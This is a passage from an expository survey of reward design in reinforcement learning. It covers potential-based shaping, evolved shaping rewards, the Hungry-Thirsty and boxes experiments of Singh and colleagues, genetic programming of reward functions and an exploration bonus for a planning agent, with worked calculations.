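Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya tried a third approach, in which the robot learns from the sum of the extrinsic reward and an evolved shaping reward. The term "shaping" comes from B. F. Skinner, who trained animals to perform complicated behaviour by rewarding steps towards it.

Rewarding intermediate steps can produce unintended behavior. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal, rewarding every action that brought the bicycle closer but not penalizing actions that moved it away. The cyclist learned to ride in tiny circles near the start, because it earned rewards during the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost none during the other half.

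Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to prevent this. They give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pay the agent for the change in potential when it moves from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is the same one the agent applies to future rewards (0.9 in the corridor). Ackley and Littman's animals learned from a difference of this form with $\gamma=1$, but it was their only reward and they looked no further ahead than the next step.

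To see why potential-based shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged, add up the shaping rewards that an agent collects from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$, each discounted by its delay:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. If the task ends at $s_T$ and the final state has a potential of 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. If the task never ends, the term $\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to 0 if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases the total depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the value of every policy from a given state, so the policy that was best before is still best. A cyclist with this reward would lose whatever it had gained by riding toward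 the goal when it rode away again.

In the corridor with food in square 5, a good potential can be each square's value under the best policy: 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for squares 1 to 4, and 0 for square 5, where the task ends. A move from square 3 to square 4 then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, while a move from square 3 to square 2 earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The last move earns 1 for the food and −1 from shaping, which also totals 0. Every move to the right earns 0 and every move to the left earns less, so the agent can tell whether a move was good after a single step, before it has learned where the food is.

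Someone who already knew these values would not need to train an agent. Elfwing notes that the 1999 result specifies the form a safe shaping reward must have, but not which potential a designer should choose.

### What evolved with the shaping rewards

Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, used evolution to choose the potential. The genes also set parameters such as the learning rate, the discount factor and the temperature, which determines how often the agent tries actions it does not currently rate best.

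One test was the mountain-car task, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Elfwing's thesis, which includes an earlier version of the paper, reports that the best evolved solution improved initial performance more than tenfold and reached robust policies more than 60 times faster. Evolution had tuned the potential and the learning settings together, so these gains can't be credited to shaping alone. In a foraging task, the group evolved the potential and settings in simulation and transferred them to a real Cyber Rodent, which learned about as well as the simulated one.

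Two of the evolved settings suggest that the shaping reward was helping the agents learn. The temperature soon fell to almost zero, so the agents explored little and nearly always took the action they rated best. The number that controls how far back an agent spreads credit for a reward also became small. An agent that gets informative feedback at every step has less need to pass a distant reward back along its path. In 20 simulated runs of Elfwing's colony, the agents that mated more often, which he took as a sign of better shaping for mating, also tended to have a lower value for this setting.

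### Why shaping amounts to a head start

In 2003, Eric Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect as giving the agent different starting estimates. Compare two agents. One learns with the shaping reward, and its estimate for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $Q(s,a)$. The other gets no shaping reward, but each of its initial estimates is higher by $\Phi(s)$. Suppose both move from $s$ to $s'$, receive an ordinary reward $r$ and choose $a'$ next. Each corrects its estimate in proportion to the difference between what it found and what it expected. For the agent with shaping, this difference is

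$$\big[r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

and for the other it is

$$r+\gamma\big[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\big]-\big[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\big].$$

The two expressions are equal, so both agents make the same correction, and their estimates for a state always differ by $\Phi(s)$. This difference doesn't affect their choices if they choose by comparing the estimates for different actions in the same state, as nearly all such agents do. An evolved potential is therefore equivalent to an inherited first guess at the value function.

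Experience gradually replaces that guess. With a learning rate of 0.1, each correction keeps nine tenths of the old estimate, so after 22 corrections less than a tenth of the original guess remains directly in the estimate, though some of it lasts longer in the estimates for neighbouring states. The agent with shaping continues to receive the shaping reward, but its estimates come to offset the potential exactly, so it ends up with the same preferences it would have had without shaping.

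### When a head start is not enough

Singh and colleagues named Elfwing's work as the closest to their own, but they objected from this result that what psychologists call intrinsic reward doesn't wear off in this way. A shaping reward also tends to be of little use in a changing world. In their own experiment, boxes stay empty for half of the agent's life, so a shaping reward for opening them would help only if its effect lasted until the food arrived.

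Their more basic objection concerns agents that can't reach the best policy. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the policy that is optimal for the original reward, but this doesn't help an agent that can't learn that policy because its life is too short or its memory or senses are too limited. An agent that plans with a wrong model of the world may even get stuck when it follows the policy that looks optimal under the fitness-based reward, as happened in their foraging experiment. Such an agent needs a reward that permanently changes what it does, which potential-based shaping is designed not to provide.

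An agent's short lifetime is, on its own, a weaker reason to reject shaping. Singh and colleagues point out that lifetime fitness usually depends more on how efficiently an agent learns than on how well it would perform after unlimited practice. But that is also a reason to give the agent a head start, and Elfwing's evolved potentials provided a large one.

The disagreement can be put in terms of expected fitness, $J$. If the candidates include every potential-based reward as well as others, then

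$$J(r_F)\ \le\ \max_{\Phi}J(r_F+F_{\Phi})\ \le\ J(r^{*}),$$

where $F_{\Phi}$ is the shaping reward built from potential $\Phi$. The first inequality holds because a potential of zero everywhere gives back the fitness-based reward $r_F$. The second holds because $r^{*}$ is the best of all the candidates. How much fitness a restriction to shaping rewards costs depends on the agent. If it lives long enough in a stable world, and its learning method and senses allow it to find the best policy, the fitness-based reward will eventually lead it there, and shaping only has to make the journey shorter.

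In that situation, shaping is the safer choice. If the search happens to pick a poor unrestricted reward, that reward can mislead a robot for as long as it operates. A poor potential gives the robot bad initial estimates, which it can correct only if it keeps trying actions it doesn't rate highly. The agents in Elfwing's experiments had evolved to try such actions very little.

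## A reward for drinking when only eating counts (2009 and 2010)

A search that isn't restricted to shaping rewards can include functions that reward an agent for anything it perceives, for as long as it lives. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, ran such a search in a small world where only eating adds to fitness, but an agent can't eat while it is thirsty. They tried thousands of reward functions, and the best one also rewarded the agent very slightly for not being thirsty.

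### The Hungry-Thirsty world

The world is a 6 by 6 grid of squares. Walls divide it into four rooms, and gaps in the walls connect them. One corner has food and another has water. The program picks these two corners at random at the start of each life, which gives 12 possible layouts, and they stay fixed for all 75,000 steps. At each step, the agent can eat, drink or try to move in one of four directions.

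Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent is not thirsty. It relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to the agent's fitness. Drinking works only at the water and adds nothing to fitness. After a drink, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step, so a drink lasts ten steps on average and the agent can't just stay at the food. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), which uses a version of this world, gives the walk between food and water as 5 steps in the easiest layouts and 16 in the hardest.

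The agent perceives its position, its hunger and its thirst, and learns by a standard method called Q-learning. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted future reward. When the action earns a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the agent updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b)\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which was 0.99. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.

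The reward could depend only on hunger and thirst, so four numbers defined a reward function. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 sets of four numbers between −1 and 1. They tested each set with several learning rates and amounts of random exploration, and judged it by its best result so that one unsuitable setting wouldn't count against it.

### Three classes of reward function

They compared three classes of reward function, each more general than the one before:

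- A simple fitness-based reward is positive when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise.
- A fitness-based reward has one value when the agent is not hungry and another value the rest of the time, which can be negative.
- An unconstrained reward can have a different value for each combination of hunger and thirst.

The best simple fitness-based reward did very poorly. The best fitness-based reward did better, and many unconstrained rewards did better still throughout the agent's life. These were the values of the best one:

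| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row has the most influence on how it responds to thirst. The thirst penalty is the difference between that row's two values, −0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.04. The bottom row oddly gives the agent more for being thirsty, but the agent can be thirsty and not hungry only if thirst returns just as it eats, which happens by chance after one meal in ten. The agent can't control this, so each meal is effectively worth 0.55 on average.

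Fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties did better than the best fitness-based reward. With so many candidates, luck may partly explain which one scored highest. But luck is unlikely to explain why every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a positive thirst penalty.

### Optimistic initial values

The agent can do nothing about hunger until it finds food, but a negative reward for being hungry still helps because it changes how the agent's initial estimates, which are close to 0, compare with what it experiences. Subtracting 0.01 from the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best, since it lowers the discounted total of every policy by the same amount, 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1.

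Suppose the agent is next to a wall. Its initial estimates are random numbers between −0.001 and 0.001, and they happen to be 0.001 for walking into the wall and 0.0005 for the next best action. The learning rate is 0.1. With a simple fitness-based reward, the agent bumps into the wall, gets a reward of 0 and stays where it is. Its new estimate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.000999. Unless a random action leads it away, it will bump into the wall about 700 times before the other action looks better. If the reward is −0.01 instead, a single bump lowers the estimate to just below 0, and the agent tries something else.

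The same thing happens across the grid. Each action the agent tries is worse than expected, so untried actions look better, and it tries them in turn. Its initial values are optimistic because it starts out expecting about 0, while a life without food is worth about −1. Singh and colleagues give this explanation for the negative values in the best fitness-based rewards of their 2010 boxes experiment. In 2009 they had only presumed that this was why the simple rewards did so badly.

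Wiewiora's proof about shaping rewards supports them. The negative baseline is a shaping reward of the kind Elfwing evolved, with a potential of 1 everywhere, which gives $\gamma\times1-1=-0.01$ at each step. Lowering every reward by 0.01 therefore has the same effect as raising every initial estimate by 1, and this effect wears off with experience. The effect of the thirst penalty is not guaranteed to wear off. The agent receives the penalty at every step on which it is thirsty, so a large enough penalty can change which behaviour is best.

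### Why the reward for water has to be small

The winning reward function ranked somewhere in the middle for how long it kept the agent free of thirst. Under some other reward functions the agent was thirsty much less often, but not being thirsty was so rewarding that it didn't eat enough.

A rough calculation shows how this happens. Suppose one agent stays at the water and drinks whenever it is thirsty. Another drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and walks back, or turns round early if it gets thirsty on the way. If the distance is $d$ steps and every move succeeds, the second agent reaches the food on a fraction $0.9^{d}$ of its trips and then eats ten meals on average. A complete trip takes $21-10\times0.9^{d}$ steps on average, including trips that it cuts short. Its fitness per step is therefore

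$$\frac{10\times0.9^{d}}{21-10\times0.9^{d}},$$

or about 0.39 at a distance of 5 and 0.10 at a distance of 16. The agent that stays at the water has a fitness of 0.

The next table gives each agent's average reward per step. The reward for being hungry and not thirsty varies, as shown in the first column, while the other three rewards keep their values from the winning reward function.

| Reward for hungry and not thirsty | Staying at the water | Going back and forth, 5 steps | Going back and forth, 16 steps |
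|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

With the winning value of −0.01, going back and forth is better at either distance. With 0.1, staying at the water is better when the food is 16 steps away, and with 0.5, staying is better at both distances. Staying becomes better at a thirst penalty of about 0.12 for the longer distance and 0.39 for the shorter one.

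This doesn't fully explain why fitness peaked as low as 0.04. Part of the reason may be that some moves fail and the agent sometimes acts at random, which makes real trips slower and lowers both limits. Learning may matter too. If being hungry and not thirsty earns a positive reward, staying at the water soon looks better than actions the agent has not tried, and the agent may take a long time to find the food.

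With no penalty, the agent has to learn the value of drinking from food alone, and that value has to propagate back through its estimates across as many as 16 squares. A penalty of 0.04 makes a drink worth about 0.4 over the ten steps it lasts, almost as much as a meal, and the benefit starts immediately.

In this calculation, the winning reward function leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so its advantage probably comes from faster learning. A shaping reward that rewarded the agent when its thirst ended and penalized it when thirst returned might have helped in the same way. The 2009 search did not include such rewards because its candidates depended only on the agent's current state.

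### The general problem with rewarding a means

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studied this kind of failure in a world with three states. The agent waits in a neutral state, passes through a middle state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward $M$, and then returns to the neutral state. If the wait lasts 100 steps on average, the agent can reach the goal about once every 102 steps. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the middle state a reward of $M/20$. An agent that stays there then collects about five times as much reward as one that keeps going to the goal. Under the reward the designer intended, that agent receives −1 at every step, which is the worst possible result.

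Marklund and colleagues proved that even a slight mistake can do this. They considered mixing the value of a state, meaning the future reward it leads to, into the reward for being there. However small the proportion, the agent gets stuck at the means if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. Their theorem covers only the three-state world, but they expect the same problem wherever the end is hard to revisit and the means is easy to revisit. Hungry-Thirsty has both features, since the agent can drink repeatedly at the water but must make a new trip for every spell of eating. The longer the trip, the smaller the reward for not being thirsty has to be.

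In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) completely replaced an agent's reward with the correct value of each action. In a three-room grid, the agent did no better than one with random negative rewards, apparently because it preferred a loop of rewarding squares to the goal. The agent did well when they instead added the change in value to the ordinary reward, as in potential-based shaping.

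People make the same mistake when they write rewards by hand. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent for Hungry-Thirsty, and 53% submitted a reward function under which the intended behaviour was not the best one in every layout. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, so they set those rewards to 1 and −1. They also gave the agent 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which made drinking forever the best policy. Most participants chose rewards this way, by rating how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

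Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, used the same world to test a score for how closely a reward function's ranking of different behaviours agrees with a person's ranking. In a study with 11 practitioners, the success rate at choosing reward functions that trained good agents rose by 41% when they had access to this score.

### Other learners, other winners

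Rewarding the agent for not being thirsty, as in the 2009 result, is not always best in this world. When Booth and colleagues ran their own search with Q-learning, the best of 5,196 reward functions at a discount factor of 0.99 gave −0.05 for being hungry and 0.5 for not being hungry, whether or not the agent was thirsty. This is a fitness-based reward with a negative baseline. They also tested 107 rewards written by participants, each with Q-learning and three deep-learning algorithms. For two of the deep-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, the best reward was 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, a simple fitness-based reward of the kind that had done so poorly in 2009.

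Unlike the original, their version of the world restarts every 200 steps. The Q-learning agents trained for 2,000 of these episodes, more than five times the original lifetime. This gave them more time to learn from food alone that drinking is valuable, which may be why they didn't need a thirst penalty, though the study did not test this explanation. When the study lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the ranking of the reward functions changed almost completely. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

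An earlier comparison also suggests that the thirst penalty was not always important. Dabney and Barto used a different learning method in Hungry-Thirsty and improved the reward step by step, calculating which small changes would raise fitness. The resulting reward did almost as well as both the 2009 winner and a reward that ignores thirst, which gives 1.0 for becoming not hungry and −0.1 otherwise. The reward that ignores thirst seems to have done about as well as the winner.

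### Evolving programs that compute a reward

Trying every combination is practical when a reward function has four numbers. If the reward could also depend on which of the 36 squares the agent was in, it would have 144 numbers to set. With only two options for each, that would make more than $10^{43}$ reward functions.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, instead used genetic programming, which applies mutation and selection to computer programs. He chose PushGP, which evolves programs in the language Push. Spector, in *Genetic Programming with Push*, explains that Push has very simple syntax and passes data through stacks, with a separate stack for each type of data. An instruction takes its inputs from the top of a stack and puts its result back there. For example, a program might put the agent's thirst (1 if thirsty, 0 if not) and the number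 −0.04 on the stack, then multiply them, giving a reward of −0.04 whenever the agent is thirsty. A mutated Push program nearly always runs, whereas random changes to programs in most other languages usually produce code that won't run.

The computer starts with random programs and scores each one by the average fitness of agents that learn from its rewards in a sample of the 12 layouts. It then mutates and combines programs to make the next generation, and is more likely to pick those with higher scores.

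When the programs received only hunger and thirst as inputs, the best evolved reward did better than the 2009 winner. Niekum attributes this to finer values, since the evolved programs weren't limited to the numbers on the original list. He then added the agent's horizontal and vertical position as inputs. This search fell behind at first because it had many more programs to explore, but it overtook the two-input version after about ten generations and ended with a slightly better reward. Food and water are always in corners, so a reward that depends on position could encourage the agent to look there, although it couldn't indicate which corner has the food, because that changes from life to life.

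He also tested whether useless inputs would hinder evolution. In two more runs, he gave the programs two or four extra inputs, each a random whole number from 0 to 4, and progress slowed only a little. This is encouraging for larger problems, but random inputs may be easy to discard because a program that uses them gives different rewards for the same situation. An input that correlates with success in only some layouts could be harder to reject.

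Niekum, Barto and Spector's *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) names three kinds of problem where a search for reward functions might be especially useful. The first is a distribution of environments, as in Hungry-Thirsty, where the reward can encode what all layouts have in common and the agent can learn the rest. The second is an environment that changes during the agent's life. If the food and water move, the agent's estimates go out of date, but a reward for not being thirsty still encourages it to find the water again. The third is a short life, in which an agent that has to learn the value of drinking for itself may have little time left to use it. In a note on the paper, the bibliographer W. Langdon describes the gain from evolved rewards as slight when nothing changed, and larger when the environment changed or the agents were short-lived.

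### Is the reward for water extrinsic?

Singh and colleagues called the reward for water an "emergent extrinsic reward". This is surprising because drinking adds no fitness, and they themselves described thirst and water as not directly related to fitness. They did not explain the label, but it may reflect a contrast with their other experiment, where the best reward encouraged the agent to open boxes and they called it intrinsic. In 2010, they wrote that they expected extrinsic rewards to come from objects or other sources of basic needs, and intrinsic rewards from behaviour such as play and exploration. Water fits their description of extrinsic rewards well, since thirst is as much a bodily need as hunger.

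Niekum, by contrast, called his evolved rewards for the same world intrinsic. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) treats the reward for eating as extrinsic and learns an intrinsic reward that helps the agent with drinking. The paper follows the deep-learning usage, in which any reward added to the task reward counts as intrinsic.

The definition based on how directly an event leads to fitness does not support the 2009 labels either. An agent that has just drunk is at least 5 steps from its next meal, whereas an agent that opens a box containing food can eat on the next step. By that definition, opening a full box is more extrinsic than drinking.

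## A reward for opening boxes before there is food in them (2009 and 2010)

Singh and colleagues' other experiment uses the same grid of four rooms as Hungry-Thirsty, but the food is in boxes that the agent has to open. In one version, the boxes are empty for the first half of the agent's life. Opening them during that time adds nothing to fitness, but the best reward function encourages it.

### The boxes world

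At the start of each life, the program puts two boxes in two of the four corners. This gives six possible layouts, and the boxes stay where they are for life. The agent can move in four directions, open a box or eat. A meal works like this:

1. The agent walks to a closed box that contains food and opens it.
2. The box is half-open for one step. If the agent eats at this moment, it gets the food and its fitness rises by 1.
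3. One step later the box is fully open, whatever the agent did, and any uneaten food has escaped. An agent that ate is satiated for this one step and then hungry again.
4. From then on, the box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. Once closed, it contains food again.

The agent learns by Q-learning, as in Hungry-Thirsty. It perceives its position, its hunger, whether its square contains food, and, from anywhere on the grid, the state of both boxes. If we leave out the moments when a box is half-open, the 36 squares and four combinations of open and closed boxes make 144 situations. With six actions in each, the agent has 864 values to estimate.

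The reward could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes, but not on the agent's position. Only seven combinations of hunger and box states were possible, so seven numbers defined a reward function. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 sets of these numbers and averaged the fitness of each over 200 simulated lives.

Singh and colleagues ran the search under two conditions. In the constant condition, a life lasts 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contain food. In the step condition, a life lasts 20,000 steps, but the boxes are empty for the first 10,000. Agents in both conditions therefore have the same amount of time to eat. The researchers intended the empty half as an extreme version of childhood, when an animal can play but nothing it does affects its fitness yet.

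### Reading the winning rewards

In both conditions, the best reward function achieved higher fitness than the best fitness-based one, which can depend only on hunger. These were their values:

| Situation | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
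| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The two rows with a half-open box show the reward for opening one. In the constant condition, the agent gets 0.2 or 0.1, although it is still hungry and its fitness has not changed. In the step condition, it gets −0.01, but a hungry agent gets −0.05 in every other situation, so this is the best reward it can get until it eats. Although negative, this reward is enough to favor opening boxes if the agent chooses between actions by comparing their values.

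This incentive is larger in the constant condition than in the step condition. In the constant condition, if the other box is open, opening a box raises the reward from −0.05 to 0.2, a gain of 0.25. Eating at the next step then earns 0.7 instead of −0.01, a gain of 0.71. If the other box is closed, the gains are 0.12 for opening and 0.35 for eating. In both cases, opening is worth about a third as much as eating. In the step condition, opening gains only 0.04, while eating gains 0.55 or 0.35, so opening is worth roughly a tenth as much.

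The reward for opening boxes was smaller in the step condition, where the boxes start out empty, even though play matters more there. Singh and colleagues had expected intrinsic motivation to be more striking in this condition, and the agent's behaviour was more striking. One possible reason for the smaller reward is that no other reward competes with opening boxes during the empty half, so even a slight preference can determine what the agent does. The search also tried only a coarse set of values, and a somewhat larger reward might have done equally well.

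### Half a life without food

In the step condition, an agent with the best fitness-based reward gets −0.01 per step for 10,000 steps whatever it does, so opening a box earns the same as walking into a wall. The agent may open many boxes as it tries out its actions, but it has no reason to prefer opening them.

Secondary reward can't help this agent either, because opening a box has never led to food. If an agent consistently seeks out boxes during the empty half, the reason must be a primary reward.

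With the winning reward, opening a box earns the agent 0.04 more than anything else it can do. Q-learning passes this advantage back from square to square, so the agent learns the way to each box through the gaps in the walls. The route differs between layouts, and the inherited reward contains only what is true in all of them, that opening boxes is worthwhile.

The agent can't learn to eat during this time, so when food arrives, it still has to learn by trial and error that eating works at a half-open box. But choosing among six actions in a place it already visits regularly is much easier than finding two boxes in the grid.

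With this head start, agents with the winning reward gained fitness at a nearly constant rate from step 10,000 onwards, Singh and colleagues found. Agents with the best fitness-based reward gained it slowly at first and then faster, because they still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

In the constant condition, a reward for opening can help for a simpler reason. An agent that has just opened its first box gets food only if it eats at the next step. If it picks one of its six actions at random, it misses the food five times out of six. A fitness-based reward gives the agent no more for those openings than for any other step without food, but the winning reward function rewards each one immediately, so the agent has a reason to return.

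The winning reward in the step condition stays the same for life, even though the agent's circumstances change halfway through. None of the candidates could reward play more in youth than in adulthood. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) let evolution vary the weights of three intrinsic rewards during training in two small grid worlds. A reward for novelty dominated early in both, but the benefit over the task reward alone was uneven.

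### One box or two

Agents with the winning reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box, waited for it to close, and opened it again.

The reward for eating helps to explain this difference because it provides part of the incentive to play. Every meal adds the same amount to fitness, but in the constant condition, opening a box and eating from it earn a total of 0.9 if the other box is open and 0.4 if it is closed. An agent that stays at one box always gets 0.4, because the other box is closed. After each meal it also spends an average of nine hungry steps beside an open box, at −0.05 each, and one step at −0.02 when the box has closed, so its total for the whole cycle is −0.07. If the boxes are five steps apart, an agent that runs between them gets 0.9 for about half its meals.

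Whether running between the boxes really produces more food is disputed. Singh and colleagues argue that it does in most layouts, because an open box takes ten steps on average to close and the average trip takes fewer than ten. Dabney and Barto disagree. They calculated the chance that the agent's current box closes before it could reach the other one, and put it at 68%. Since this is more than half, they concluded that the best policy is to stay at one box. (The distances they list actually give about 57%.)

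But this probability doesn't settle the question, because what matters is the number of meals per step. If a box closes after the agent walks away, the agent loses nothing, because the box will contain food when the agent returns. An agent that stays at one box needs one step to open it, one to eat and ten on average for it to close, so it gets a meal every 12 steps. An agent that goes back and forth has to walk, but the boxes close while it is away. The next table uses Dabney and Barto's distances and assumes that every move succeeds and that the agent waits if it finds a box still open.

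| Steps between boxes | Number of layouts | Meals per 100 steps, staying at one box | Meals per 100 steps, going back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| 15 | 1 | 8.3 | 5.8 |

Going back and forth is better in half the layouts and slightly better on average, with 8.6 meals per 100 steps. The agent can do better than either strategy by sometimes turning back. Suppose the boxes are ten steps apart and the other box is closed when the agent finishes eating. The agent can set out for that box and turn back if the one it just left closes within the first four steps. It then reaches a closed box after 8.2 steps on average, compared with ten if it waits. When the agent can turn back, using both boxes is better in five of the six layouts, which supports Singh and colleagues. But moves sometimes fail in the real experiment, so trips take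 longer and the advantage is smaller.

The choice between one box and two probably matters less than how quickly the agent learns. Dabney and Barto repeated the constant condition with a different learning method and compared rewards in 30 sampled environments. Their totals work out to about 395 meals per life for a simple reward based on fitness and 446 for the reward from Singh and colleagues' search, a gain of 13%. An agent that stayed at one box and never made a mistake would get about 830. Both agents therefore missed many meals for reasons other than strategy, such as slow learning, random actions and failed moves.

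Dabney and Barto's own search started from a random reward and after only 30 lifetimes found one that led to about 461 meals. Agents with this reward learned very quickly in some layouts and failed to learn in others. Because the search compared rewards only by total fitness, fast learning in some layouts could make up for failure in others.

### Too much play

In the step condition, some reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time than the winning one did, but their agents got less food because they didn't take the time to eat after opening a box. Singh and colleagues concluded that the best reward strikes a "fine balance" between playing with the boxes and eating. Of the early searches, this one gives the clearest evidence of such a balance. Eating competed with play in this search, whereas in Hungry-Thirsty it competed with drinking, which meets a bodily need.

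When a box is half-open, the agent can either eat or start walking to the other box. Eating delays its next opening by one step, so an agent that gets enough reward for opening boxes, and little for eating, gets more reward overall by leaving the food.

It is unclear how precisely the reward for opening boxes must be balanced against the reward for eating. Singh and colleagues plotted fitness against the thirst penalty in Hungry-Thirsty, but not against the reward for opening boxes. A rough calculation suggests that this reward could have been larger. With boxes five steps apart, an agent that eats takes about 9.5 steps from one opening to the next, and skipping the meal saves at most one step. Skipping it therefore increases long-run reward only if opening is worth more than eight times as much as eating. In the winning reward functions, opening was worth at most a third as much as eating.

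Smaller rewards for opening could still slow learning, since an agent that already gets plenty of reward from opening boxes has less reason to try eating. Rewarding the agent for every step on which both boxes are open could also go wrong, because it would continuously reward rushing between them. If the agent also got less reward when satiated than when hungry, each meal would reduce its reward.

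### What the designers chose in advance

Singh and colleagues included the state of the boxes among the inputs to the reward function so that it could encourage playing with them. The relevance of boxes was therefore built in, but the search could still have made opening a box no more rewarding than the other things a hungry agent can do. That it made opening a box more rewarding is a real result. But no candidate could reward the agent for entering a new square, for example, so the experiment can't show whether a more general kind of curiosity would have worked better.

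They also chose which values to try, based on their earlier experience with this world. If the search tried every combination, its 54,000 candidates included fewer than five values on average for each of the seven numbers. The exact values in the table therefore mean little. In the constant condition, for instance, the winning reward gives a hungry agent a lower reward when one box is open than when none are. This may help to drive the agent away from the box it has just emptied, or it may be an accident of the search. Singh and colleagues report that the differences in fitness between the types of reward were highly significant (*p* < 0.00001), but this doesn't establish that each number in the winning reward matters.

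The simulated world favoured play. Singh and colleagues chose the 10% closing probability by experiment to make running between the boxes worthwhile. Playing was also safe, although they note that a childhood could include events that reduce fitness. The boxes were the only objects in the grid and the only places where food would later appear, so the agent's play in the half of its life without food is close to a rehearsal for feeding. A young animal's play is often less obviously useful, and it may involve many objects that never matter. An evolved reward for play in such a world would have to work without information about which objects those are.

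## A reward for exploring, and what the agent's limits have to do with it (2010 onward)

When boxes always contained food, a Q-learning agent with enough time would have learned the best behaviour from a reward for food alone, so a reward for opening boxes mainly helped it learn faster. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent planned with a wrong model of its world, which more practice didn't correct. The best reward for that agent was mostly a reward for exploring.

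### A worm that moves when eaten

The world is a 3-by-3 grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and the agent can change rows only in the left column. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, fitness rises by 1 and the agent is satiated for one step. A new worm then appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. A life lasts 10,000 steps.

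The agent perceives only its position, whether it is hungry, and whether there is a worm on its square. Its recent history would be useful, because a corridor it has found empty stays empty until it eats again. But the agent plans as if its current perceptions were the complete state of the environment.

It does this by counting. If it has taken action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $n_{s,a}$ times, and $n_{s,a,s'}$ of those led to state $s'$, it takes the probability of reaching $s'$ to be

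$$\hat T(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{n_{s,a,s'}}{n_{s,a}}.$$

At every step it finds the plan that would earn the most discounted reward if these probabilities were correct, and follows it. It acts at random only to break ties.

With the fitness-based reward, which is 1 when the agent is satiated and 0 otherwise, this planner ate an average of 1.09 worms per lifetime, while an agent that moved and ate at random ate 60.5.

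The planner gets stuck because of its first meal. Until then every plan looks worthless, so it wanders at random and eventually eats a worm, say in the top corridor. The only useful thing it now knows is that stepping into the end of the top corridor sometimes reveals a worm. So it steps out and back in again, but it finds nothing, because the new worm is in another corridor and will stay there until it is eaten. Each failure lowers the agent's estimate of the chance, but after 99 failures and one success the estimate is still 1%, and the agent has never met a worm anywhere else.

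### The winning reward

Singh and colleagues searched rewards of the form

$$r=\beta_F\,\phi_F+\beta_c\left(1-\frac1c\right),$$

where $\phi_F$ is 1 if the agent is satiated and 0 if not, and $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this state. The second term is an exploration bonus. Only the ratio of the two weights affects which plan looks best, so the search amounted to choosing how much eating should count relative to exploring, and whether either should count negatively. The best weights were $\beta_F=0.147$ and $\beta_c=0.989$, and with them the agent ate 408.7 worms in an average life.

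| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Repeating an action in the same state after 1 step | 0 |
| Repeating it after 2 steps | 0.49 |
| Repeating it after 10 steps | 0.89 |
| Repeating it after a very long time | just under 0.99 |
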